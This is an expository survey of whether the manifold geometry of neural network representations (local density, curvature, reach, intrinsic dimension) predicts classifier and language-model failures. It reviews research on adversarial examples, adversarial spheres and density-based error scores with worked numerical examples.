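# Manifold irregularity in learned representations and whether local density or curvature predicts model failure

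## Representations, manifolds and the failures to be predicted

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers for an input, called the input's representation at that layer. Researchers often describe the representations of many inputs as points on or near a low-dimensional surface, which they call a manifold. According to several accounts of why networks fail, errors are concentrated where data points are sparse, where the surface bends sharply, where no smooth surface fits the points, or where an input lies away from the surface. A reliable link between this geometry and errors would be useful because one can compute the geometry before anyone knows the right answer.

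### From a dataset to a cloud of points

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The first layer of an image classifier turns these numbers into a new vector, the next layer turns that vector into another, and so on until the last layer gives a score for each possible label. When ten thousand photographs pass through the network, their vectors at the fifth layer form a cloud of ten thousand points. The sixth layer gives a different cloud for the same photographs.

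With text, researchers must also choose which vector represents a prompt. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Later layers revise each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The last token's vector therefore carries information about the whole prompt, and researchers commonly use it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, did this with 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text and three open language models. At each layer they studied, this gave 10,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

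Nobody can look at such a cloud directly, so the usual picture, used in *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005), is a flat sheet curled up like a swiss roll in three-dimensional space, with the data scattered over it. Locating a point in the space takes three numbers, but locating one on the sheet takes only two, the distance along the roll and the height, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Cayton's definition generalises this: a set is a d-dimensional manifold if one can flatten a small neighbourhood of every point onto ordinary d-dimensional space, continuously and reversibly.

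The tangent plane at a point is the flat plane that touches the sheet there and runs in the same direction. Curvature, or bending, is how fast the sheet pulls away from that plane as you move away from the point. Local density is the amount of dust near a point relative to the volume searched.

The reach of the sheet is the largest distance within which every point of the room has a single nearest point on the sheet. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) gives a formula for it. The reach is the smallest value of |p − q|² / 2h over all pairs of points p and q on the surface, where h is the distance from q to the tangent plane at p. On a sphere of radius 1, two opposite points give 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, and the reach is 1. A smaller sphere bends more and has a smaller reach. If two neighbouring turns of the roll are nearly flat and 2 centimetres apart, two points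 facing each other across the gap give 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 centimetre, half the gap, however gently the sheet bends. So a small reach can come from a sharp bend or from two parts of the surface that almost touch. The second case also causes trouble for any method that looks for nearest neighbours, because dust on the next turn can be close through the air but far away along the sheet.

### The manifold hypothesis

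The idea that real data behave like the dust on the sheet grew out of work on compressing data. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, one of the first algorithms for unrolling such a surface. Isomap links each data point to its nearest neighbours, estimates distances along the surface from the shortest paths through these links, and then lays the points out in fewer dimensions so that the distances between them match those estimates. Cayton gave the example of a video of a person turning their head, which suits the method because each frame has thousands of pixels but little except the angle of the head changes between frames. He added that researchers were still exploring how far real datasets have this structure.

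Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. They started from the manifold hypothesis, the premise that real-world data concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it, and treated a learned representation as a set of coordinates on that manifold. Many researchers use this hypothesis to explain why deep learning works at all. The number of examples needed to learn a surface depends mainly on the surface's own dimension, d. Koulakis and Seibold restate a result that the worst-case error of the best possible fit to n noisy points shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes 4 times the data for a two-dimensional surface and 64 times for a ten-dimensional one, regardless of the number of pixels.

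*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives a precise form to the question of whether the hypothesis holds for a given dataset. The user fixes a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and a tolerated error. The algorithm then decides, with high probability and up to constant factors, whether some manifold within those limits passes close enough to the data. Without limits on volume and reach, a manifold could pass through any finite set of points. The paper is mathematical and draws no conclusions about images or text. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) points out that the 2013 paper omits the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as published.

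Later work has mostly loosened the hypothesis. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) thought this unlikely even for handwritten digits, since an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. They proposed several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. To test this, they compared one image generator trained on all the digits with a set of generators, one per digit, using the same amount of computation. They measured the distance between generated and real images, where a lower score is better. The single generator scored 19.1 and the set scored 13.5. When they split the training images at random instead of by digit, the set scored 23.7, so the gain came from splitting by class and not from using more generators. The result did not hold on CIFAR-100, a collection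 of small photographs in 100 classes, where the split by class did worse. Brown and colleagues attributed this to having too few images in each class.

Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because a vocabulary is a finite list and a finite set of points has dimension zero under the standard definitions. Schulte and Rügamer show that the representations in hidden layers also have dimension zero, because finite sequences of tokens can produce only countably many points. By contrast, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the hidden states of tokens in context lie on a smooth manifold. Taken literally, the two claims conflict. It seems more sensible to treat the manifold as an idealisation, a smooth surface that approximates the points at the scale of the gaps between them, and to ask how closely it fits.

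Many papers use "manifold" even more loosely. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats any set of representations as a "neural manifold", so the representations of all dog pictures form one manifold and those of all cat pictures form another. A set that contains the representations of a single class is a class manifold, and it need not be smooth. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes machine learning's use of "manifold" as an abuse of the term.

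Even where a smooth surface exists, nobody observes its curvature or reach in ordinary data. Koulakis and Seibold explain that the process that generated the data is unknown, the dimension is uncertain, and the sampling can be uneven. To get values close to the truth, they had to build their own image sets by shifting, rotating and resizing simple shapes in small, regular steps. Any figure for the curvature of real representations is an estimate, usually with unknown error.

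### Three senses of "irregular"

A manifold can be called irregular when the data cover it unevenly, with many points in some regions and few in others, even if the manifold itself is flat. The network has trained on few examples from the sparse regions, so its predictions there may be unreliable.

The sheet is also irregular where it bends sharply, as at the tight inner turns of the roll. Data points may cover these turns as evenly as the rest of the sheet. The worry is that a rule which holds on one patch may fail a short distance away.

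The most serious kind of irregularity is a place where no manifold fits. For example, a surface may narrow to a sharp point, meet a curve, or cross another surface. Robinson and colleagues believe they have found such places among the token embeddings of Mistral 7B, an open language model. The tokens "ember" and "P" appear to sit on cusps, which are sharp exposed tips, and ":" and "ly" on pinch points, which are like the joints in a string of sausages. They identified these points by eye in a three-dimensional projection and call them putative.

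Sparse sampling, high curvature and sharp tips are distinct in theory but hard to separate in data. If points are sparse, a point's nearest neighbours lie further away, so a plane fitted to them covers a larger patch and the surface looks more curved than it is. High curvature in turn increases the number of points needed. One term in the sample size given by Fefferman and colleagues is the volume divided by the reach to the power d, where d is the surface's dimension, so halving the reach multiplies that term by 4 on a two-dimensional surface and by 1,024 on a ten-dimensional one. A very tight bend also looks the same as a sharp tip in a finite sample. The statistical test of Robinson and colleagues rejects a neighbourhood in both cases, so an "irregular point" is best understood as one whose neighbourhood fits no smooth manifold of low curvature.

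### Which space, and which failure

Researchers have measured geometry in at least five kinds of space.

| Space | What one point stands for |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | One image as pixel values |
| Token embedding table | One entry in a model's vocabulary, without context |
| Hidden states in context | One token in one prompt, at one layer |
| A generator's outputs | One generated image |
| Embeddings of a separate model | One image or text, as a second network encodes it |

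A finding in one of these spaces does not automatically hold in another. For example, Brown and colleagues prove that an image generator that continuously transforms random noise from a connected region produces a connected set of outputs. If the real data come in separate pieces, the generator must also produce outputs that fall between them, such as images partway between a 2 and an 8. Comparisons between layers can also mislead. Schulte and Rügamer found that standard estimates of dimension rise over the early layers of a network, although they also prove that the true dimension cannot rise for most architectures.

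Two models can also differ in geometry within the same kind of space. Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, share a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens. Robinson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a smooth, gently curved manifold at 40 tokens in Mistral and 33 in Llemma, and they report that the pattern of irregularities differs markedly. When a company keeps its model's hidden states private, an outsider can still run the model's answers through an open encoder and measure the resulting embeddings. These measurements need the most care, because the geometry depends on the encoder as well as on the answers.

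The failures differ as much as the spaces do. A classifier fails on an image when it gives the wrong label, which can be checked against a stored list of correct labels. A language model's answer has to be checked against a source, because fluent wording doesn't show that it is true. A malformed image, such as one of a hand with six fingers, has no correct counterpart to compare it with, so people or another model must judge it. Instability under rewording means that a model gives different answers to questions with the same meaning, so detecting it requires a group of prompts. Some of those answers may be right. Robinson and colleagues predict this instability for prompts that contain irregular tokens, but they leave the experiment to future work. Lost accuracy under distribution shift means that a model does worse on data that differ from its training data, such as photographs from a different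 hospital. It has to be measured for a given model over a whole dataset, because no single input shows it.

### Three levels of prediction

A geometric score can be used to predict which inputs a model will fail on (input level), which class of inputs will have the most errors (class level), or which of several models will do worst (model level). A score can succeed at one of these levels and be useless at another.

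For classes and models, the usual measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by a curvature score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by error rate. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. Spearman's formula multiplies this sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), which is 120 for five models, and subtracts the result from 1. The correlation is therefore 0.8, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 8 score at least this high, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in fifteen.

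For single inputs, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting one half. If three failures have scores 9, 6 and 3, and four successes have scores 7, 5, 2 and 1, the failure has the higher score in 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every failure above every success gives 1.

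A measure can rank classes perfectly by error rate and still predict individual failures poorly, as a hypothetical ten-class example shows. Suppose each class has 100 test images, and a classifier gets one image wrong in the first class, two in the second, and so on up to ten in the tenth, for a total of 55 failures and 945 successes. Suppose also that the average local dimension of the classes rises in the same order, so the rank correlation between dimension and error at class level is 1. If each image is scored by the average dimension of its class, all images within a class tie, and the AUROC there is 0.5. Over all 1,000 images the AUROC is about 0.66, entirely because the score identifies the harder classes. Flagging every image in the worst class catches 10 failures, misses 45, and raises 90 false alarms. Scores that vary from image to image might do better, or might even rank failures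 below successes within every class, and the perfect correlation between classes is compatible with either.

Across the classes of a real dataset, the correlation between dimension and accuracy is much weaker. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and compared it with the accuracy of three classifiers. Accuracy was lower on classes of higher dimension, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.27. These are statistically significant, but dimension accounts for only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in accuracy between classes. Giving high-dimensional classes more weight in training raised one classifier's accuracy from 61.38 to 61.77 per cent. Each class has a single dimension estimate, so the estimates cannot be used to rank images within a class.

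## Errors away from the data manifold

The oldest manifold account of failure concerns deliberately altered images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a classifier mislabel any image it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels by a barely visible amount. They called the altered images adversarial examples. According to the manifold account, which came later, training determines how a network behaves on the surface in raw pixel space where natural images lie, but has very little effect on how it behaves a short distance off that surface.

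Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold, which random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, fit that description. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise averaging 0.1 per pixel, which moves an image further, caused no errors in the same network. The direction in which an image moves therefore matters far more than the distance. Images altered to cause errors in one model also caused errors in the others, at rates between 2 and 87 per cent depending on the pair.

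Szegedy and colleagues compared errors to the rational numbers to explain how they could be rare yet so close to correctly classified inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "negative" otherwise. A real number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, and so to be labelled correctly, but every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a network trained on photographs should learn such a strange rule.

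### A linear classifier on a plane

Their own explanation was that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the data. In a three-dimensional example, every data point has coordinates (x, y, 0), so the data lie on a flat plane, and one class has x = 1 and the other x = −1. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x + w₂y + w₃z and chooses the first class when the score is positive. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, every data point has score x, because z = 0, so the classifier is right on all of them whatever w₃ is.

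Gradient descent can't correct w₃, because it changes each weight in proportion to the matching coordinate of the training points, and here the third coordinate is always 0. The weight therefore keeps its random initial value. Suppose that value is 10. The point (1, 0, 0) has a score of 1, and within the plane it would have to move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. If it moves straight down by 0.11, its score becomes 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the label flips. The shortest distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For this point, the distance is 1/√101, or just under 0.1, and the shortest step is less than 6 degrees from the perpendicular to the plane. If w₃ were 0, the boundary would be perpendicular to the plane and the distance would be 1.

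Images have many unused directions where this example has one, so the leftover weight on each can be much smaller than 10. With 100 unused coordinates and a leftover weight of 1 on each, the weights have a combined length of √100 = 10, and the label flips just as easily.

Real data vary a little in every direction. Tanay and Griffin analysed this case too, using normally distributed points with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of these points, so it would hardly affect test accuracy. They also showed that the tilt is avoidable. In one toy problem, the left half of every image is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained linear classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly, so the only way to change its answer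 was to turn black into white. The training images did not constrain its response to uneven patterns within the right half, but it gave those patterns no weight. In their other experiments, the tilt depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. Such a penalty would also remove the tilt in the plane example, since it shrinks w₃ towards 0 and nothing in the data counteracts this.

### Many directions off the surface

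In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain adversarial examples mainly in terms of codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the data surface. If photographs of 3,072 numbers lay on a 128-dimensional surface, the codimension would be 2,944. To withstand every small change, a classifier has to be correct throughout a full-dimensional tube around the surface, but training points cover very little of that tube. For a flat two-dimensional surface in d dimensions, their upper bound on the share of the tube that lies near a training point is π/d, even when the points cover the surface completely. That is about 3 per cent in 100 dimensions and 0.3 per cent in 1,000.

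They tested the idea on two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The right-hand column below gives the share of random directions that would fall within the same 10 degrees, calculated from geometry alone.

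| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension the measured angles are almost uninformative, because nearly every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle. At codimension 1 the angles differ from chance, but the perpendicular also points at the other circle, where one would expect the label to change. The fall in robustness is better evidence for the account than the angles.

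The same experiments show that high codimension isn't enough to cause errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, was almost never wrong on the images that fooled the networks, at any codimension. When a point moves straight off a well-sampled circle, the closest training point usually stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs with their correct labels. On two parallel planes, networks trained this way on 6,498 points were still easier to fool than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. Their analysis led them to modify adversarial training. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports that the modified method achieved state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST but only competitive results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten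 classes.

The dimension of the input also has a limited effect on how easily a classifier is fooled. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 784 to 40,000 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller.

### The dimpled boundary

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an account of how a network's decision boundary comes to lie so close to its data. In this model, the boundary moves quickly towards the image surface early in training until the two almost coincide, which the paper calls clinging. The boundary then slowly develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes if the network's score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the surface,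 but then a tiny step in that direction changes the label. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since the step leads off the surface rather than towards real images of the other class.

The model may also explain a puzzling result from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images until a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a second network only on these images. The second network still classified a good share of ordinary test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the alterations push one class slightly below the first network's boundary and the other slightly above it. The second network's boundary then follows this shifted surface, dimples back towards the original surface, and ends up close to the first network's boundary.

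Clinging and dimpling are directly visible in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is indirect. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That distance was already small before training began, so the fall is weaker evidence than it is in the small examples.

To measure the direction of adversarial changes in real images, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. They divided the length of each change by the length of its part along the estimated surface, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular change. They also measured how much further an image has to move if it must stay on the surface. ImageNet, in the last row, is a large collection of photographs.

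| Dataset | Dimensions of surface and pixel space | Ratio for a random direction | Measured ratio | Distance to an error on the surface, relative to the unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The measured ratio is higher than chance only on CIFAR-10. If the score is roughly linear over such short steps, confining a step to a randomly oriented surface would lengthen it by the factor in the third column, and the measured increase in distance also exceeds that factor only on CIFAR-10. So adversarial changes do lie mostly off the surface, but high codimension alone would produce that. Only one of the three datasets supports the stronger claim that networks build up especially steep scores in the perpendicular direction.

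The estimated surfaces are also crude. On average, a CIFAR-10 image lay 7.88 units from its reconstruction, while the adversarial changes were about 0.3 units long. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers trained the autoencoder on two classes.

Researchers disagree about what adversarial training does to such a boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt, while Shamir and colleagues think it only deepens the dimples. Under either view, the remaining errors should lie closer to the data manifold, so finding them there doesn't favor one view over the other.

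### Errors that stay on the surface

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that these transformations could produce from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, so the adversarial change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. Much of this result would be expected by chance. With the letter and font fixed, the manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so a random step would have a perpendicular component more than 99 per cent as long as the step itself.

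Their more informative finding is that classifiers also make errors on the manifold itself. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Such images were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but the team found them in every dataset it tried. The changes also made visual sense, such as removing the tail from an 8 or the collar from a pullover.

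As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, ordinary test errors and on-manifold adversarial examples both became rarer. Unrestricted adversarial examples stayed about as easy to find, except in adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by deliberate search, and that vulnerability to off-manifold changes is a separate problem. If they are right, a model's resistance to off-manifold changes is a poor predictor of its error rate on normal inputs.

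The evidence is strongest for the constructed letters. For handwriting, clothing and faces, the team had to learn the manifold with image generators, one per class. They acknowledge that the relation is weaker for clothing and that most of their altered faces don't look realistic. Some of the "on-manifold" images were probably slightly off the manifold.

### Two concentric spheres

The clearest case of errors on a known manifold comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifier has to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A rule that compared each point's distance from the centre with 1.15 would never be wrong.

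In 500 dimensions, the team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors without leaving the sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions they found no errors, but that doesn't prove that none exist.

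A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers, one for each axis. The network makes no errors if every number lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. It met this condition when trained on unlimited data, but when it was trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers fell outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues still estimated its error rate at only about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 394 numbers and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so its score depends on roughly the average of the numbers, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. The network misclassifies only points that lie mostly along axes whose numbers are outside the range. More training doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution, errors appeared within 1,000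 steps, because training lowers the average loss and can do this even as the worst-case loss rises.

Their theorem applies to any classifier that is correct on at least half of the inner sphere. Let μ be the share of the sphere it misclassifies, and let d be the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then d is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

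The proof starts from an older result that, among all error regions of a given size on a sphere, a single round cap around a pole is the furthest from the other points on average. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. This is tiny in high dimensions, so almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever pole one picks. A cap that contains a share μ of the points therefore begins only Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above the equator, and most points are about that far from the cap.

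In 500 dimensions one standard deviation is 0.045, so an error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the largest possible for that rate, so even the best arrangement of the same number of errors would have put them only slightly farther away.

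The spheres also show that density and curvature do not always indicate where a model fails. Points cover each sphere uniformly, and curvature is constant, at 1 on the inner sphere and about 0.77 on the outer. A score based on either property is therefore the same for every point on a sphere, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. The same is true of any measure that depends only on the data distribution, because rotating a sphere leaves that distribution unchanged. A trained network's errors, however, occur in particular directions, which its weights determine. A detector based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which nearby data vary, would therefore also be unable to separate errors from correct predictions on a sphere.

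The two spheres can still be compared, but only as whole classes. In 2,000 dimensions, a version of the simpler network that was too small for the task had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, which is less curved and more thinly covered. A comparison of only two classes can't separate the effect of density from the effect of curvature or from chance.

The counterexample applies to the input space. A network's hidden layers may stretch and fold a sphere, so the density or curvature of the resulting representations could vary from point to point. The counterexample also does not cover measures that involve the network itself, such as the curvature of its loss.

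### Where each side has given ground

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that Gilmer and colleagues sampled the spheres too thinly to draw conclusions about a well-learned manifold. The sampling was thin, but no experiment could make it dense, because placing a training point within 0.18 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than 10³⁷⁰ points. Nearest neighbours do not help either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere, about 1.64 away, than to others on its own, about 1.84 away. The errors are not inherent in the task, however, because the same paper constructs a robust classifier for the spheres by another method, and *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) derives one with guarantees from any sufficiently accurate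 classifier.

Much of the dispute depends on which toy problem is more like real data. The circles are one-dimensional and have up to 500 perpendicular directions. The spheres have 499 dimensions and only one perpendicular direction, so almost the only possible errors are on the surface. Natural images probably lie on a surface of moderate dimension with very many perpendicular directions, which is closer to the circles.

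Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply directly to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had an average distance of only 1.3, far closer than necessary. An adversarially trained network reached about 5.0 despite a higher error rate of 1.4 per cent. So on real digits, unlike on the spheres, a network can become much more robust to adversarial examples without making fewer errors.

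Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that changes designed specifically to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier do fool it on MNIST, while the adversarially trained network resists them. Shamir and colleagues leave open why changes made for one network so often fool another, which Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Shamir and colleagues also describe their model as compatible with a rival explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in images that people don't notice.

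These experiments date from 2013 to 2021 and used classifiers of images or simple shapes. They don't transfer directly to a language model, since someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens from the vocabulary and can't move an input vector slightly off the surface. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, still gives the sphere argument as one reason that robustness is hard in high dimensions, but says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It adds that real data may be closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere. Such data can be dense in some places and sparse in others, so local density might predict errors that it could not predict on the spheres.

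## Low local density as a predictor of error

Sparse regions of the data could cause errors because training fits a network's outputs only at the training examples. The farther apart those examples are, the more the output can vary between them while fitting them equally well, so training may arrive at a wrong function.

Suppose the correct output and the network's output each change by at most L per unit of distance, and the network is exactly right at some training point. Then its error at distance r from that point is at most 2Lr. This bound is a worst case, and a network may still get every input in a sparse region right if the same label applies throughout.

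Errors also occur where examples are dense. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog stays ambiguous however many similar photographs the training set contains. More data would remove what researchers call epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Low density can indicate only epistemic uncertainty.

### Two estimates of density

The most direct estimate uses nearest neighbours. Take a point, find its k-th nearest neighbour among n training points, and call the distance to that neighbour r. The estimated density is then

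density = k / (n · V_d · r^d)

where d is the dimension of the surface and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (π for a flat disc). Suppose 10,000 points lie on a sheet and the tenth-nearest neighbour of one of them is 0.1 centimetres away. The disc around that point has an area of 0.0314 square centimetres, so the estimate is 10 / (10,000 × 0.0314), or about 3 per cent of the data per square centimetre.

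When the exponent d is large, a little noise in the distances can look like a large difference in density. A 10 per cent increase in the radius cuts the estimate by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, in two dimensions, but by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, in 20 dimensions.

The same arithmetic weakens the case that low density causes errors. In 20 dimensions, neighbours in a region with a tenth of the density are only 12 per cent further away, since 1.122²⁰ is about 10. The error bound is proportional to this distance, r, so it also rises by only 12 per cent.

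If the dimension d is the same everywhere, ranking points by density is equivalent to ranking them by r, and an error in d doesn't affect the AUROC. If the dimension varies, as Brown and colleagues argue it does between classes of images, the densities have different units and are no more comparable than points per square centimetre and points per cubic centimetre.

The second common estimate fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to the training representations. If μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction, the Mahalanobis score of a representation h is

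(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of the data, in standard deviations, and squares the result. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a point 2 units from the centre scores 1 in the first direction and 400 in the second. If the data are Gaussian, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the score, so a high score means low density.

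Real data may not be Gaussian. If the data form a ring, the empty middle gets the lowest possible score, as if it were the densest place. Image researchers often reduce this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class. The score is also hard to compute in many dimensions, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer data points than dimensions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes a version called robust density estimation, which reduces the number of dimensions and then uses an estimate of Σ that is less sensitive to outliers.

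### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides anywhere from 1 to 3 centimetres, all equally likely. Measured by side, the probability density is 0.5 per centimetre for every tile. Measured by area, it is 0.25 per square centimetre for the smallest tiles and 0.083 for the largest, because the same small range of side lengths covers a range of areas three times as wide at the large end. Switching from side to area therefore puts the largest tiles in a sparse region without changing the tiles.

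Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible change of coordinates can alter which points have low density. Under an invertible function f, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches volume there. A suitable f can therefore make the density uniform, so that no point stands out, or rank the points in almost any order. If p is the true density and s is the desired score, stretching a single coordinate by p(x)/s(x) makes the new density at f(x) equal to s(x). Le Lan and Dinh also construct a function that swaps the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

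These are mathematical results about the true density, so they would hold even with more data or a better estimator. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a large range of values, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A density score flags only the dark grey pixels, because the white ones share a very small range of values and so have the same density as the black ones. A person would see the white pixels as the obvious outliers.

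Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same result in any coordinates that preserve all the information. A network computes its answers from its representations, which is a reason to prefer them to pixels, but different representations can produce the same answers. In a simple network whose neurons output either zero or a positive value, one can multiply a neuron's output by 100 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 100. Every prediction stays the same, but that neuron now dominates the distances between representations, so the nearest neighbours can change. The Mahalanobis score does not change, because Σ compensates for the rescaling, but a nonlinear change of coordinates would alter it too.

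Dividing the density of ordinary data by that of background data avoids the problem, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren and colleagues proposed for text in 2023, applies this idea. It subtracts a point's Mahalanobis score under a broad background dataset, such as general web text, from its score under the ordinary data. If both distributions are Gaussian, the difference is a constant minus twice the logarithm of the density ratio. Le Lan and Dinh point out that such a ratio requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Changing the background dataset can change how points are ranked.

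### Feature collapse

Local density in a hidden layer can also be high for an input unlike anything in the training data, because the network determines each input's position. For example, a classifier that separates bananas from tomatoes by colour alone would place a yellow taxi among the bananas, in one of the most crowded parts of its representation space.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) describes feature collapse as a basic weakness of classifiers. A network can discard any information it does not need to separate the training classes, including information that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. No density estimate can recover this information from the representation.

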